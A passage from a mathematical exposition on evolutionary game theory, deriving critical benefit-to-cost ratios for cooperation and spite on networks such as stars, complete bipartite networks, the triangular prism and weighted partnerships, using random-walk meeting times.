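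When N = 2k, the neighbours of a cooperator's rivals share the cooperator's type for as long, on average, as the cooperator's own neighbours do. The cooperator and its rivals therefore benefit equally from cooperation. Complete bipartite networks with equal sides are one example.

### The complete network

If everyone has a tie to everyone else, k = N − 1. Then N/k − 2 = −(N − 2)/(N − 1), and

b* = −(N − 1).

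On a complete network, the threshold is −2 for three people and −99 for a hundred. It is negative because everyone a cooperator helps is also a rival, so no positive benefit can make selection favour cooperation.

The same reasoning explains why spite can be advantageous. A spiteful individual loses c and does a total harm of h, split equally among the other N − 1 individuals, so each of them loses h/(N − 1). The spiteful individual competes with all of them and gains on each if h/(N − 1) > c, that is, if h/c > N − 1. In a group of ten with c = 1 and h = 12, the spiteful individual loses 1 and each of the others loses about 1.33. Everyone is worse off, but the spiteful individual is about 0.33 ahead of each rival, and this difference is what matters under weak selection.

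In a population of 1,000, the same act would lower the average payoff of the others by only 0.012, so the spiteful individual would fall behind them by almost the full cost of the act. The remaining rivals would gain as much relative to the victim as the spiteful individual does, without bearing any cost. The act would be worthwhile only if the harm exceeded 999 times its cost, so the effect matters only in small groups.

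### The triangular prism

An infinite threshold doesn't require a bipartite network, in which the places form two groups with ties only between the groups. A triangular prism consists of two triangles, 1-2-3 and 4-5-6, joined by the ties 1-4, 2-5 and 3-6. It isn't bipartite, because a bipartite network can't contain a triangle, but N = 6 and k = 3, so N = 2k and the threshold is infinite.

There are three kinds of pair. Let x be the meeting time for two people in the same triangle, y for two counterparts, and z for two people with no tie between them, such as 1 and 5. By symmetry it doesn't matter which of the two walkers moves first, so

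x = 1 + x/3 + z/3,

y = 1 + 2z/3,

z = 1 + (x + y + z)/3.

The solution is x = 24/5, y = 27/5 and z = 33/5. The remeeting time is 1 + (2x + y)/3 = 6, as expected.

A one-step walk ends elsewhere in the same triangle with probability 18/27 and at the counterpart with probability 9/27, so t_1 = (18x + 9y)/27 = 5. A three-step walk ends at its start with probability 2/27, elsewhere in the triangle with probability 12/27, at the counterpart with probability 7/27, and at one of the two places without a tie to the start with probability 6/27, so t_3 = (12x + 7y + 6z)/27 = 5. Returns to the start lower the average by exactly as much as walks to the more distant places raise it.

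They cancel only over the whole history. In any one round, the benefit can help or hurt the cooperators, depending on who cooperates. The table lists every way the two types can divide the prism. For each one, it gives the expected number of rounds the population spends in that division without selection, starting from one cooperator, and the effect of b on the drift per round, d_3 − d_1, in units of 1/81.

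| Division between the types | Expected rounds | Effect of b per round | Total effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person against five | 6.00 | −2 | −12.00 |
| Two in the same triangle against four | 2.83 | +2 | +5.65 |
| Two counterparts against four | 1.35 | 0 | 0 |
| Two people without a tie against four | 0.22 | −10 | −2.19 |
| One triangle against the other | 0.94 | +12 | +11.30 |
| Three in a line against three in a line | 1.19 | −2 | −2.38 |
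| Two neighbours and a separate third person against the other three | 0.03 | −12 | −0.38 |

The effects of the benefit on the fixation probability add up to zero. A lone cooperator harms its own prospects by helping, because when another member of its triangle dies, the third member competes with it for the vacant place and has received part of the benefit. Once cooperators hold a whole triangle, most of their help stays among them and the benefit works strongly in their favour, but the population spends too little time in that state for this to do more than offset the earlier harm. The cost counts in every round, so the fixation probability is 1/6 − δc/3 to first order, whatever the value of b.

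The infinite threshold therefore applies to cooperators who start at random places. Chen and colleagues derived a threshold for any particular starting arrangement on a regular network by comparing the cooperators' chance of taking over with n/N. On the prism, their formula gives 30 for two cooperators in the same triangle and 12 for three who fill a triangle, but the threshold is still infinite for two at matching corners of the two triangles. They also found a network where a lone cooperator has a threshold of 28 but a certain arrangement of several cooperators has an infinite one. For fixed k, these differences shrink as the population grows, because the thresholds of all arrangements converge to k.

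### Strong ties within pairs

So far all ties have had the same weight. Now suppose that ties differ in weight but that everyone divides their time in the same way, for instance half with one person and a quarter with each of two others. Total weights are equal, so p_ij = p_ji, and the return probability is

p_i = Σ_j p_ij p_ji = Σ_j p_ij².

This is also the probability that someone who picks a neighbour twice, in proportion to time spent, picks the same one both times. Its reciprocal,

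κ = 1/Σ_j p_ij²,

is the *Simpson degree*, named after an index that ecologists use to measure the diversity of species. It is an effective number of neighbours. With k equal ties it equals k, and with unequal ties it is lower than the number of neighbours. In the example it is 1/(1/4 + 1/16 + 1/16) = 2.67, although everyone has three neighbours. The average remeeting time is N as before, so the threshold is the regular one with κ in place of k:

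b* = (N − 2)/(N/κ − 2).

Suppose that everyone has one partner with a tie of weight w and k other neighbours with ties of weight 1. The partner's share of a person's time is w/(w + k) and each other neighbour's share is 1/(w + k). The squares of the shares add up to (w² + k)/(w + k)², and in a population much larger than k,

b* ≈ κ = (w + k)²/(w² + k).

With ten other neighbours, the threshold is 11 if w = 1, 6.43 if w = 5, 3.64 if w = 10 and 1.76 if w = 30. As w grows, the threshold approaches 1, the lowest possible value, at which selection favours any help that is worth more than it costs. Allen and colleagues point out that this limit is the same however disordered the network of other ties is, as long as everyone has one strong partner. A walker then nearly always goes to the partner and straight back, so p_i is close to 1 for everyone.

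Strong partnerships can even make cooperation possible on a complete network. Let everyone have one partner with a tie of weight w, and ties of weight 1 to all N − 2 others. The total weight at each place is w + N − 2, so

b* = (N − 2)/[N(w² + N − 2)/(w + N − 2)² − 2].

We multiply the numerator and denominator by (w + N − 2)². The denominator becomes N(w² + N − 2) − 2(w + N − 2)², which equals (N − 2)[(w − 2)² − N]. The factor N − 2 cancels, leaving

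b* = (w − 2 + N)²/[(w − 2)² − N].

With w = 1, the threshold is −(N − 1) again. In a population of four or more, it is positive only if w > √N + 2. Among 100 people, the tie to the partner must therefore be more than 12 times as strong as any other tie for the threshold to be positive. In that population, the threshold is 62 at w = 20 and 4.2 at w = 98, where people spend half their time with their partner.

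In large populations, a tie of the required strength takes up only a small share of each person's time. When w = √N + 2, the partner's share is (√N + 2)/(N + √N), which is 10.9% among 100 people and only 1% among 10,000, although in the second case the tie must be 102 times as strong as the others. Cooperation becomes possible once partners spend somewhat more than this share of their time together, but just past that point it requires an enormous benefit.

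### Equal time, divided differently

If everyone spends the same total time with others but divides it differently, each place has its own Simpson degree κ_i = 1/p_i. The remeeting times still average N, so the two sums in the formula for b* are

Σ_i π_i τ_i = N and Σ_i π_i τ_i p_i = (1/N) Σ_i τ_i/κ_i.

We can write the second sum as N/κ̃, where

κ̃ = N²/Σ_i (τ_i/κ_i).

This is the effective degree 1/p̄ from the previous section. With κ̃ in place of k, the regular formula is exact at any population size:

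b* = (N − 2)/(N/κ̃ − 2).

Allen and colleagues conclude in *Evolutionary games on isothermal graphs* that selection can favour cooperation if the effective degree κ̃ is less than N/2, spite if κ̃ is greater than N/2, and neither if κ̃ = N/2. One of their examples is a random network of 30 people with an average of 5.6 neighbours, where κ̃ is about 2.47. The critical benefit-to-cost ratio is therefore about 2.76, less than half the average number of neighbours.

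The effective degree is a harmonic average of the Simpson degrees, so the smallest values dominate it. The average has weights that depend on remeeting times, and their effect depends on how quickly a random walk's position becomes independent of its starting point. The *spectral gap* g, which is 1 minus the second-largest eigenvalue of the matrix of shares p_ij, measures this speed, and a larger gap means a faster loss of dependence. Allen and colleagues prove that no remeeting time can be much longer than N/g, which limits the weight of any one place. If g stays above zero as the population grows, the effective degree lies between gκ_H and κ_A/g in the limit, where κ_H is the unweighted harmonic average of the Simpson degrees and κ_A is the ordinary average. These bounds are wide unless g is close to 1. With g = 1/2, they range from half the harmonic average to twice the ordinary one.

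The bounds are of little use for a population of weakly connected islands, because a walk takes very long to leave an island and g is close to zero. But for islands of equal size that each look the same from every place, Allen and colleagues found that κ̃ approaches the harmonic average of the islands' own Simpson degrees as the ties between islands become very weak.

Suppose 50 people form a ring, another 50 form a complete network, and very weak ties connect everyone in one group to everyone in the other. On its own, the ring would have a threshold of 2.09 and the complete network one of −49. The combined population has an effective degree of 3.84 and a threshold of 4.08. If both groups grow, the average number of neighbours increases without limit, but the threshold approaches 4. The threshold can be lower if the ring is much larger than the complete network and the ring's ties alternate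 between strong and weak. In the extreme limit, the effective degree falls to 1 while the average number of neighbours still grows without limit.

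## Stars and complete bipartite networks: why cooperation is never favoured

In a star, one individual, the centre, is tied to each of n leaves, which have no ties to one another. The critical benefit-to-cost ratio is infinite for every star with two or more leaves. The rule b/c > k would suggest a threshold of about 2, as on a large ring, because the average number of neighbours is 2n/(n + 1), slightly below 2. The estimate 1/p̄ also gives 2n/(n + 1).

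### Solving the star

A star has only two kinds of pair. Let x be the meeting time for walkers at the centre and a leaf, and y the meeting time for walkers at two different leaves. In the first case, half the time the walker at the leaf moves to the centre and they meet. Otherwise the walker at the centre moves to a random leaf, which is the other walker's leaf with probability 1/n. In the second case, either walker's move leads to the centre. The equations are

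x = 1 + (n − 1)y/(2n),

y = 1 + x,

and the solution is

x = (3n − 1)/(n + 1), y = 4n/(n + 1).

If two walkers start together, at the centre or at a leaf, the first move always leaves one at the centre and one at a leaf. Every remeeting time is therefore 1 + x = 4n/(n + 1), even though the centre has n times as many neighbours as a leaf.

The centre's stationary weight is 1/2 and each leaf's is 1/(2n). A walk from the centre always returns after two steps, and a walk from a leaf returns with probability 1/n. Hence

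Σ_i π_i τ_i p_i = [4n/(n + 1)] × [1/2 + 1/(2n)] = 2.

The denominator of b* is this sum minus 2, which is exactly zero. Fotouhi and colleagues reach the same result by the same route.

With three leaves, x = 2, y = 3 and every remeeting time is 3. The average meeting times are t_1 = 2, t_2 = 1 and t_3 = 2, so

ρ_C = 1/4 − δc/8

to first order. The probability falls as the cost rises, and the benefit doesn't appear at all. With c = 1 and δ = 0.01 it is 24.875%, compared with 25% without selection. For n leaves, the formula is ρ_C = 1/(n + 1) − δc(n − 1)/(n + 1)².

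### Two sides of any size

A star is the simplest *complete bipartite network*. Such a network has m people on one side and n on the other, and each person is tied to everyone on the opposite side and to nobody on their own side. Buyers and sellers in a small market might form one if every buyer trades with every seller.

Let x now be the meeting time for two people on opposite sides and y the meeting time for two people on the same side. If the walkers are on the same side, any move puts them on opposite sides. If they are on opposite sides, the one that moves lands on the other's place with probability 1/n or 1/m, depending on which side it moves to. So

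y = 1 + x,

x = 1 + ½ y(n − 1)/n + ½ y(m − 1)/m.

Replacing x by y − 1 in the second equation gives y(m + n)/(2mn) = 2, and therefore

y = 4mn/(m + n).

This is also the remeeting time at every place. Someone on the side of m has stationary weight 1/(2m). Each of their neighbours has m neighbours in turn, so their return probability is 1/m. On the side of n, the values are 1/(2n) and 1/n. The sum in the denominator is then

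Σ_i π_i τ_i p_i = [4mn/(m + n)] × [1/(2m) + 1/(2n)] = 2,

and the threshold is infinite for sides of any size, as long as there are at least three people. The average meeting times t_1 and t_3 both equal 4mn/(m + n) − 1, and t_2 is one less. With N = m + n,

ρ_C = 1/N − δc(2mn − N)/N².

Cooperation is never favoured on any of these networks, but the cost has a much larger effect on some than on others. Among 100 people, cooperation loses 0.0098δc on a star and 50 times as much, 0.49δc, on a complete bipartite network with equal sides. The loss is smaller on a star because the game hardly affects who reproduces. When a leaf dies, the centre is its only neighbour and fills the place whatever its payoff. Payoffs matter only when the centre dies, in one round out of a hundred. With equal sides, 50 neighbours compete for every vacant place.

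### Walks of odd length

Allen and colleagues explain the result by how random walks move on these networks. One step from any node takes a walker to the opposite side, where it is equally likely to land on each node. The second step takes it back to the original side, and the third takes it to the opposite side again, with equal probabilities as before. A walk of three steps, or any odd number, therefore ends at each node with the same probability as a one-step walk. Since t_1 and t_3 are averages of the same meeting times with the same probabilities, they are equal.

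On a complete bipartite network, a cooperator has the same neighbours as the individuals it competes with, so it never has more cooperating neighbours than they do.

### Rivals with identical neighbours

The same fact gives a simpler argument that doesn't use meeting times. Suppose someone dies on one side of a complete bipartite network. Everyone on the other side competes for the vacant place. These competitors all have the same neighbours, everyone on the side where the death occurred, so they all receive the same benefit. Their payoffs differ only because the cooperators have paid c.

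Suppose one side has three members, two of whom cooperate, and b = 5 and c = 1. Everyone on the opposite side receives 5 × 2/3 = 3.33, so defectors there earn 3.33 and cooperators earn 2.33. If b rises to 50, the defectors earn 33.33 and the cooperators 32.33. A cooperator earns c less than any defector it competes with, in every round and for every arrangement of the two types. On a ring, by contrast, the cooperator at the edge of a block has a cooperating neighbour that its rival doesn't have, and the benefit from that neighbour can exceed the cost.

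### Selection of any strength

This argument compares each round with neutral drift, so it doesn't depend on weak selection and holds for any δ that keeps all reproductive rates positive. The first-order formula works only for a narrow range of δ here. For two sides of 50 people, with c = 1 and δ = 0.025, it gives a negative fixation probability, 1% − 1.225% = −0.225%.

Let k of the rivals for a vacant place be cooperators and l be defectors, and let G be the defectors' reproductive rate. Each cooperator's rate is G − δc, so a cooperator fills the place with probability

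k(G − δc) / [k(G − δc) + lG].

If both types are among the rivals, this is less than k/(k + l), the value under neutral drift. If all the rivals are of one type, selection has no effect. The weighted share of cooperators S stays constant on average without selection, so with selection its expected value falls in some rounds and never rises. For a lone cooperator at a random place, S starts at 1/N on average, so the probability that it ends at 1 is below 1/N. The same reasoning applied to 1 − S shows that a lone defector's chance of taking over is above 1/N.

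This argument does not depend on the size or sign of b, so spite fails too. A spiteful individual pays c to harm its neighbours, but when one of them dies, it competes with individuals on its own side, not with the surviving neighbours. These competitors suffer the same harm from the opposite side as it does, so it falls behind them by c, as a cooperator would.

The result also holds for every starting arrangement, with cooperators always less likely to take over than under neutral drift. Their chance can still be high if drift alone would make it high. On a star with 99 leaves, a lone cooperator takes over with a probability just below 50% if it starts at the centre and about 0.5% if it starts at a leaf.

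For the star, there are exact formulas that show how much the benefit matters when selection is strong. Hadjichrysanthou, Broom and Rychtář (2011), in *Evolutionary Games on Star Graphs Under Various Updating Rules*, derived the fixation probability for any game, any number of leaves and any starting arrangement. de Souza and Neves (2020), in *Exact fixation probabilities for the Birth-Death and Death-Birth frequency-dependent Moran processes*, also give exact formulas for the star and study what happens as the number of leaves grows. Take a star with three leaves, c = 1 and δ = 0.5, so that cooperating costs half of the baseline reproductive rate. The formulas of Hadjichrysanthou and colleagues give these values:

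| Benefit b | Chance that a lone cooperator takes over |
|---|---|
| −0.5 (spite) | 16.2% |
| 0 | 17.4% |
| 5 | 19.3% |
| without limit | approaches 19.9% |

Under neutral drift the chance is 25%. A larger benefit helps a little at this strength of selection, because it raises the rates of all rivals equally and so makes the fixed gap δc proportionally smaller. Even an unlimited benefit doesn't raise the chance to 25%, because the leaves receive nothing while the centre defects. If the reproductive rate is e^(δf) instead of 1 + δf, the ratio of a cooperator's rate to a rival defector's is always e^(−δc), so b has no effect at any strength of selection.

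### Other games on a star

An infinite threshold rules out cooperation in the donation game but not in every game. Let a_AB be the payoff of type A against type B, and define a_AA, a_BA and a_BB in the same way. Tarnita, Ohtsuki and colleagues (2009), in *Strategy selection in structured populations*, proved for a wide class of populations that, under weak selection, A does better than B if

σ a_AA + a_AB > a_BA + σ a_BB.

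The number σ, called the structure coefficient, depends on the population and the rule of reproduction but not on the payoffs. It is related to the threshold by

b* = (σ + 1)/(σ − 1),

so an infinite threshold means that σ = 1. The condition then becomes a_AA + a_AB > a_BA + a_BB, which is the condition for A to earn more than B against an opponent who is equally likely to be of either type. The same condition holds in a very large population where everyone meets everyone. In the donation game the left side is b − 2c and the right side is b, so cooperation always fails.

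Other cooperative games can pass this test. Suppose that two people who hunt together earn 5 each, someone who hunts alone earns 0, and someone who gathers earns 2 whatever the other does. The sums are 5 + 0 = 5 for hunting and 2 + 2 = 4 for gathering, so weak selection favours hunting on a star.

For a star, Hadjichrysanthou and colleagues found a condition that is exact for any number of leaves and any strength of selection. Let r_AB be the reproductive rate of a leaf of type A when the centre is of type B. A lone A is more likely to take over than a lone B exactly when

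r_AA r_AB > r_BA r_BB.

The paper's definition of the rate r_BA misprints the payoff of B against A as the payoff of A against B. For hunters and gatherers, the condition is 1 + 5δ > (1 + 2δ)², which holds only if δ < 1/4, so strong selection reverses the outcome of this game. It can't do so in the donation game. There, a cooperating leaf's rate is lower than a defecting leaf's by δc whatever the centre does, so the product on the left is always smaller than the one on the right.

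### Which networks have this property

Let P be the matrix of step probabilities, with p_ij in row i and column j. The entries of P³ are the probabilities for three-step walks, so if P³ = P, then t_3 = t_1 whatever the meeting times are. We can work out exactly which connected networks satisfy P³ = P.

If P³ = P, then P⁵ = P³P² = PP² = P³ = P, and so on for every odd power. A one-step walk therefore has the same probabilities as a walk with any larger odd number of steps. On a network that isn't bipartite, the probability that a walk is at node j approaches π_j as the number of steps grows, wherever the walk started. On a bipartite network, a walk with an odd number of steps ends on the opposite side from its start, and the probability that it ends at a given node j on that side approaches 2π_j, because each side has half of the total weight.

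**Bipartite networks with product weights.** Here p_ij = 2π_j for every j on the opposite side. Since w_ij = w_i p_ij and π_j = w_j/W, the weight of each tie is

w_ij = 2w_i w_j/W,

a number for i multiplied by a number for j. Conversely, suppose that the weights have the form w_ij = a_i b_j, with a positive number a_i for each place on one side and b_j for each place on the other. Then everyone on the first side divides their time among the b-side in the same proportions, and everyone on the b-side does so among the first, so P³ = P. For instance, if two teachers have the numbers 1 and 3 and three pupils have 1, 2 and 5, the ties have weights 1, 2 and 5 for the first teacher and 3, 6 and 15 for the second. Both teachers spend an eighth of their time with the first pupil, a quarter with the second and five eighths with the third.

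The argument about rivals also holds when weights are unequal, because all rivals for a vacant place divide their time in the same way among the same neighbours and so receive the same benefit. They may have different chances of filling the place, but these differences are the same as under neutral drift, and a cooperator's payoff is still lower than a defector's by c.

A complete bipartite network with equal weights is one example, and so is every star, whatever the weights of its ties. In a star, we can set the centre's number to 1 and each leaf's number to the weight of its tie. Suppose the centre spends 90% of its time with one leaf and shares the rest among 20 others. Strong pairs bring the threshold close to 1 when everyone has a strong partner, but here the threshold is infinite. The favoured leaf competes only with the other leaves for the centre's place, and all the leaves receive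 the same average benefit because the centre is their only neighbour.

If the network isn't bipartite, it must be fully mixed, with p_ij = π_j for all i and j, including j = i. Each individual i must then have a tie to itself of weight w_i²/W, and the tie between different individuals i and j has weight w_i w_j/W. Allen and colleagues allow self-ties in their model. An individual with a self-tie plays against itself, and its own offspring can take its place when it dies.

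The simplest case is a group of ten in which everyone has equal ties to all ten members, including themselves. A cooperator gives b/10 to each member, so everyone receives the same benefit and a cooperator earns exactly c less than a defector. The threshold is therefore infinite, and the fixation probability is 1/10 − 0.45δc to first order. Without self-ties, a cooperator earns c + b/9 less than a defector, so the threshold is −9 and spite can succeed. Self-ties remove the advantage of spite because a spiteful individual receives the same share of the harm as its victims.

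### Bipartite networks with missing ties

A bipartite network can have a finite threshold. The line of four people is bipartite, with places 1 and 3 on one side and 2 and 4 on the other, and its threshold is 4. If the person at place 2 dies, those at 1 and 3 compete for the place. Places 1 and 4 are not tied, so only the person at 3 can have received help from place 4, and a cooperator there therefore affects who wins. A random walk from place 1 is always at place 2 after one step, but it is at place 4 a quarter of the time after three steps.

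A general inequality shows that the line is typical. Because the walk is reversible, p_ji = π_i p_ij/π_j, so the return probability is

p_i = π_i Σ_j p_ij²/π_j.

On a bipartite network, the sum runs over the opposite side, where the p_ij add up to 1 and the π_j add up to 1/2. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, Σ_j p_ij²/π_j is then at least 2, and it equals 2 only if p_ij = 2π_j for every j. Hence p_i ≥ 2π_i at every place. Combined with the identity Σ_i π_i² τ_i = 1, this gives

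Σ_i π_i τ_i p_i ≥ 2 Σ_i π_i² τ_i = 2,

and so t_3 is never less than t_1. A bipartite network of three or more people therefore never favours spite. Its threshold is infinite if it has product weights, and otherwise it is positive and finite.

On the line of four, 2π_i is 1/3 at the ends and 2/3 in the middle, but the return probabilities are 1/2 and 3/4. All trees (connected networks without loops) are bipartite. Product weights require a tie between every pair of nodes on opposite sides, and the only trees with all those ties are stars. So every tree that isn't a star favours cooperation if the benefit is large enough, including any tree made by joining stars together.

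Four people in a ring show how special product weights are. Start with the line of four and add a tie of weight w between places 1 and 4. Solving the meeting-time equations gives

b* = 4[(1 + w)/(1 − w)]².

At w = 0, b* is 4, the same as for the line. It rises to 36 at w = 1/2 and is infinite at w = 1, where the network is complete bipartite with two people on each side. It then falls to 36 at w = 2 and towards 4 as w grows further. Cooperation can be favoured at every w except exactly 1, although b* is 1,444 at w = 0.9 and 1,764 at w = 1.1.

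### The prism is different

The triangular prism also has t_1 = t_3, but P³ ≠ P because a walk can return to its starting node in three steps, by going around a triangle, but not in one. The two average meeting times are equal because several differences add up to zero.

Such coincidences are rare among small networks. Allen and colleagues computed the threshold for every connected network of up to seven people with equal weights. It is infinite for one network of three people, two of four, two of five, four of six and three of seven. All of these except the prism are complete bipartite networks. The four networks of six people, for example, are the prism and the complete bipartite networks with sides of 1 and 5, 2 and 4, and 3 and 3.

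The prism and the complete bipartite network with three people on each side both have six people with three neighbours each, and to first order in δ both give ρ_C = 1/6 − δc/3. Their probabilities differ under strong selection, for example when helping has no cost (c = 0), b = 3 and δ = 1. On the bipartite network, the rivals for any place always have equal rates, so a lone cooperator takes over with probability exactly 1/6, or 16.7%. On the prism, solving the equations for all eleven kinds of arrangement in which both types are present gives 15.4%. The benefit therefore lowers the cooperator's chance on the prism, but this effect is of order δ², so it does not appear in the first-order result.

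Even under weak selection, the prism's threshold depends on where the cooperators start, and it is finite if two or three start in the same triangle. Richter (2018), in *Properties of interaction networks, structure coefficients, and benefit-to-cost ratios*, found similar variation on larger regular networks by calculating σ for many starting arrangements. The networks had 8, 10, 12 or 14 people, with up to 10,000 networks for each population size and number of neighbours. When each person had ties to half the population, σ was always 1 for a single cooperator. For several cooperators, σ could be above or below 1, depending on the network and the arrangement, and the range narrowed slowly as the population grew. A value above 1 means a finite threshold for cooperation, and a value below 1 means that spite can succeed from that start. On a complete bipartite network with equal sides, σ is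 1 for every arrangement, because all rivals receive the same benefit wherever the cooperators are placed.

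## Six networks of four people: the inverse threshold 1/b* and spite

There are six connected networks of four people with equal ties. Earlier sections give b* for four of them: 4 for the line, infinity for the star and the ring, and −3 for the complete network. The remaining two are the complete network with one tie missing and a triangle with a fourth person attached to one corner.

In the first of these, let A and B be the two people with ties to everyone, and C and D the two without a tie to each other. Let x be the meeting time for A and B, z the one for C and D, and y the one for any other pair. Then

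x = 1 + 2y/3,

y = 1 + x/4 + y/6 + z/6,

z = 1 + y,

and the solution is x = 26/9, y = 17/6 and z = 23/6. The remeeting time is 104/27 for A and B and 23/6 for C and D. Their stationary weights are 3/10 and 1/5, and their return probabilities are 4/9 and 1/3. This gives Σ_i π_i τ_i = 173/45 and Σ_i π_i τ_i p_i = 623/405. Subtracting 2 from each leaves 83/45 and −187/405, so b* = −747/187, or about −3.99.

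In the triangle with a fourth person, let person 1 be the corner with three ties, 2 and 3 the other corners, and 4 the person outside. By symmetry, 2 and 3 have the same meeting times with 1 and with 4:

τ_12 = 1 + τ_12/4 + τ_23/6 + τ_24/6,

τ_14 = 1 + τ_24/3,

τ_23 = 1 + τ_12/2,

τ_24 = 1 + τ_12/2 + τ_14/4 + τ_24/4.

The solution is τ_12 = 71/26, τ_14 = 30/13, τ_23 = 123/52 and τ_24 = 51/13. The remeeting times are 140/39 for person 1, 369/104 for people 2 and 3, and 43/13 for person 4. The two sums are 735/208 and 4429/2496, so b* = −3828/563 ≈ −6.80. On both networks Σ_i π_i² τ_i is 1, as it should be.

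| Network | Ties | t_1 | t_3 | b* | 1/b* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Line | 3 | 2.52 | 2.90 | 4 | 0.25 |
| Star | 3 | 2 | 2 | infinite | 0 |
| Ring | 4 | 3 | 3 | infinite | 0 |
| Triangle with a fourth person | 4 | 2.53 | 2.31 | −6.80 | −0.15 |
| Complete, one tie missing | 5 | 2.84 | 2.38 | −3.99 | −0.25 |
| Complete | 6 | 3 | 2.33 | −3 | −0.33 |

On every network, t_2 = t_1 − 1. The three networks with negative thresholds are the ones that contain a triangle. A three-step walk around a triangle ends at its starting point, where the meeting time is zero, and this lowers t_3. On larger networks, a triangle doesn't always make the threshold negative.

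Spite becomes harder as ties disappear because this changes who competes with whom. On the complete network, a spiteful individual harms each rival by h/3 and gets ahead of them if h/c > 3. Without the tie between C and D, this still holds when A and B compete to replace C or D. But when A dies, C and D both compete to replace it, and a spiteful C falls behind D by c because it hasn't harmed D. The threshold therefore rises from 3 to 3.99. In the triangle with a fourth person attached to person 1, payoffs make no difference when person 4 dies, because only person 1 can fill the place. When person 1 dies, a spiteful person 2 or 3 competes with person 4, whom they have not harmed. The threshold rises to 6.80.

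### One condition for cooperation and spite

The last column of the table is the reciprocal of b*,

1/b* = (t_3 − t_1)/t_2.

On any network of three or more people t_2 is positive, so 1/b* always exists, even where b* is infinite. Dividing the condition −c t_2 + b(t_3 − t_1) > 0 by t_2 gives

b · (1/b*) > c.

Each unit of benefit thus offsets 1/b* units of cost. On the line it offsets a quarter of a unit, so cooperation is favoured only if b > 4c. On the star and the ring it offsets nothing, and on the other three networks it adds to the cost.

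With h = −b, the same condition becomes −h · (1/b*) > c. If 1/b* is negative, this is the threshold for spite given earlier,

h/c > |b*|.

Each person's payoff is an average over their neighbours, so h is the harm a spiteful individual does to someone with no other neighbours. In the triangle with a fourth person attached to person 1, a spiteful person 1 harms person 4 by h and persons 2 and 3 by h/2 each, a total of 2h. A spiteful person 4 harms only person 1, by h/3.

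The fixation probability can also be written with 1/b*:

ρ = 1/N + (δ t_2/2N) [b · (1/b*) − c] + terms of order δ² and smaller.

The table gives the change from 1/4, in units of δc, for a cooperator with b = 8c and for a spiteful individual with h = 8c.

| Network | Cooperator, b = 8c | Spiteful individual, h = 8c |
|---|---|---|
| Line | +0.19 | −0.57 |
| Star | −0.13 | −0.13 |
| Ring | −0.25 | −0.25 |
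| Triangle with a fourth person | −0.42 | +0.03 |
| Complete, one tie missing | −0.69 | +0.23 |
| Complete | −0.92 | +0.42 |

On the star and the ring, helping and harming do equally badly, because only the cost matters.

These signs hold for death-birth updating. A line of three people is a star with two leaves, so neither cooperation nor spite can be favoured on it under this rule. Maciejewski (2013), in *Reproductive Value in Graph-structured Populations*, analysed the same line under birth-death updating, where a parent is chosen first and its offspring replaces a random neighbour. Spite then succeeds if h/c is above 7/3 for a mutant starting at an end and above 18/7 for one starting in the middle. Maciejewski adds up payoffs over neighbours and compares each mutant with a neutral one starting at the same place.

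### Passing through infinity

In the first table b* goes from 4 to infinity and then to −6.80, while 1/b* falls in modest steps from 0.25 to −0.33. The difference is clearer when a tie changes gradually. Put the four people into two pairs, with a tie of weight w between partners and ties of weight 1 between everyone else. At w = 0 this is the ring and at w = 1 the complete network. The formula for partnerships on a complete network, with N = 4, becomes

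1/b* = w(w − 4)/(w + 2)².

| Weight w | b* | 1/b* |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | infinite | 0 |
| 0.1 | −11.3 | −0.088 |
| 1 | −3 | −0.333 |
| 3.9 | −89.3 | −0.011 |
| 4 | infinite | 0 |
| 4.1 | 90.8 | 0.011 |
| 10 | 2.4 | 0.417 |
| 100 | 1.08 | 0.923 |

The network and the effect of selection hardly change between w = 3.9 and w = 4.1, but b* jumps from −89.3 to 90.8, while 1/b* rises by 0.022. The inverse 1/b* is lowest at w = 1, so the complete network with equal ties favours spite more than the others do.

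An infinite threshold doesn't always separate cooperation from spite. As the weight of one tie in the ring of four varies, 1/b* falls to zero when all the weights are equal and then rises again, so b* is positive on both sides of the point where it is infinite.

### Why papers still report b*

Fotouhi and colleagues give two advantages of 1/b*. It stays between −1 and 1, and it is monotonic, so a higher value always means a network that is better for cooperation or worse for spite. When networks are ranked from best to worst for cooperation, b* starts just above 1, rises to infinity, jumps to minus infinity and then rises to just below −1. Complete bipartite networks have a 1/b* of zero. The authors also found some of their plots easier to read with 1/b*.

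They still present their formulas in terms of b*. This keeps the results comparable with earlier papers, and b* is easier to interpret because it is the benefit someone would have to provide for cooperation to spread when the cost is fixed at 1. Newer work follows the same convention. For example, *Effects of Stochastic Games on Evolutionary Dynamics in Structured Populations* (2026) also uses random walks to calculate a critical benefit-to-cost ratio, for games that can change over time.

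For a single network, either b* or 1/b* will do, since each determines the other, but the choice matters when averaging over many networks. The mean of b* for the line and the complete network is (4 − 3)/2 = 0.5, a value that no network can have. The mean of 1/b* is −0.04, which correctly suggests that the two networks nearly cancel out.

### Why b* is never between −1 and 1

The claim that |b*| > 1 on every network of three or more people is equivalent to saying that t_3 − t_1 lies strictly between −t_2 and t_2. Both halves follow from the formulas with remeeting times. For the upper half,

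t_2 − (t_3 − t_1) = Σ_i π_i τ_i (1 − p_i).

No return probability exceeds 1, so the sum can't be negative. It is zero only if every two-step walk returns to its start, which happens only in a network of two people. So a positive b* is always greater than 1.

For the lower half, we need the identity Σ_i π_i² τ_i = 1, which gives

t_2 + (t_3 − t_1) = Σ_i π_i τ_i (1 + p_i − 4π_i).

It remains to show that 1 + p_i is at least 4π_i. Allen and colleagues do this by holding i's own ties fixed and finding the weights of all other ties that make the difference smallest. Their proof also covers networks with self-ties. If there are none, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality is enough, as it was for bipartite networks. In the formula p_i = π_i Σ_j p_ij²/π_j, j now runs over everyone except i. The p_ij add up to 1 and the π_j add up to 1 − π_i, so p_i ≥ π_i/(1 − π_i). Therefore

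1 + p_i − 4π_i ≥ (1 − 2π_i)²/(1 − π_i) ≥ 0.

Everything is zero only if each person has half of the total weight, which again requires a network of two. For two people without self-ties, b* has no meaning, because the type of whoever survives the first death takes over, so each type wins with probability 1/2 whatever the game.

Strong partnerships bring b* as close to 1 as we like, but Allen and colleagues left open whether it can also come arbitrarily close to −1. With self-ties it can. Suppose that two people have a tie of weight 1 to each other and that each has a self-tie of weight s. Each then spends a share q = s/(1 + s) of the time alone. If one of them is spiteful, it earns −c − hq and the other earns −h(1 − q). Both compete for every vacant place, so the spiteful one has the advantage if h(1 − 2q) > c, and

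b* = −(1 + s)/(1 − s)

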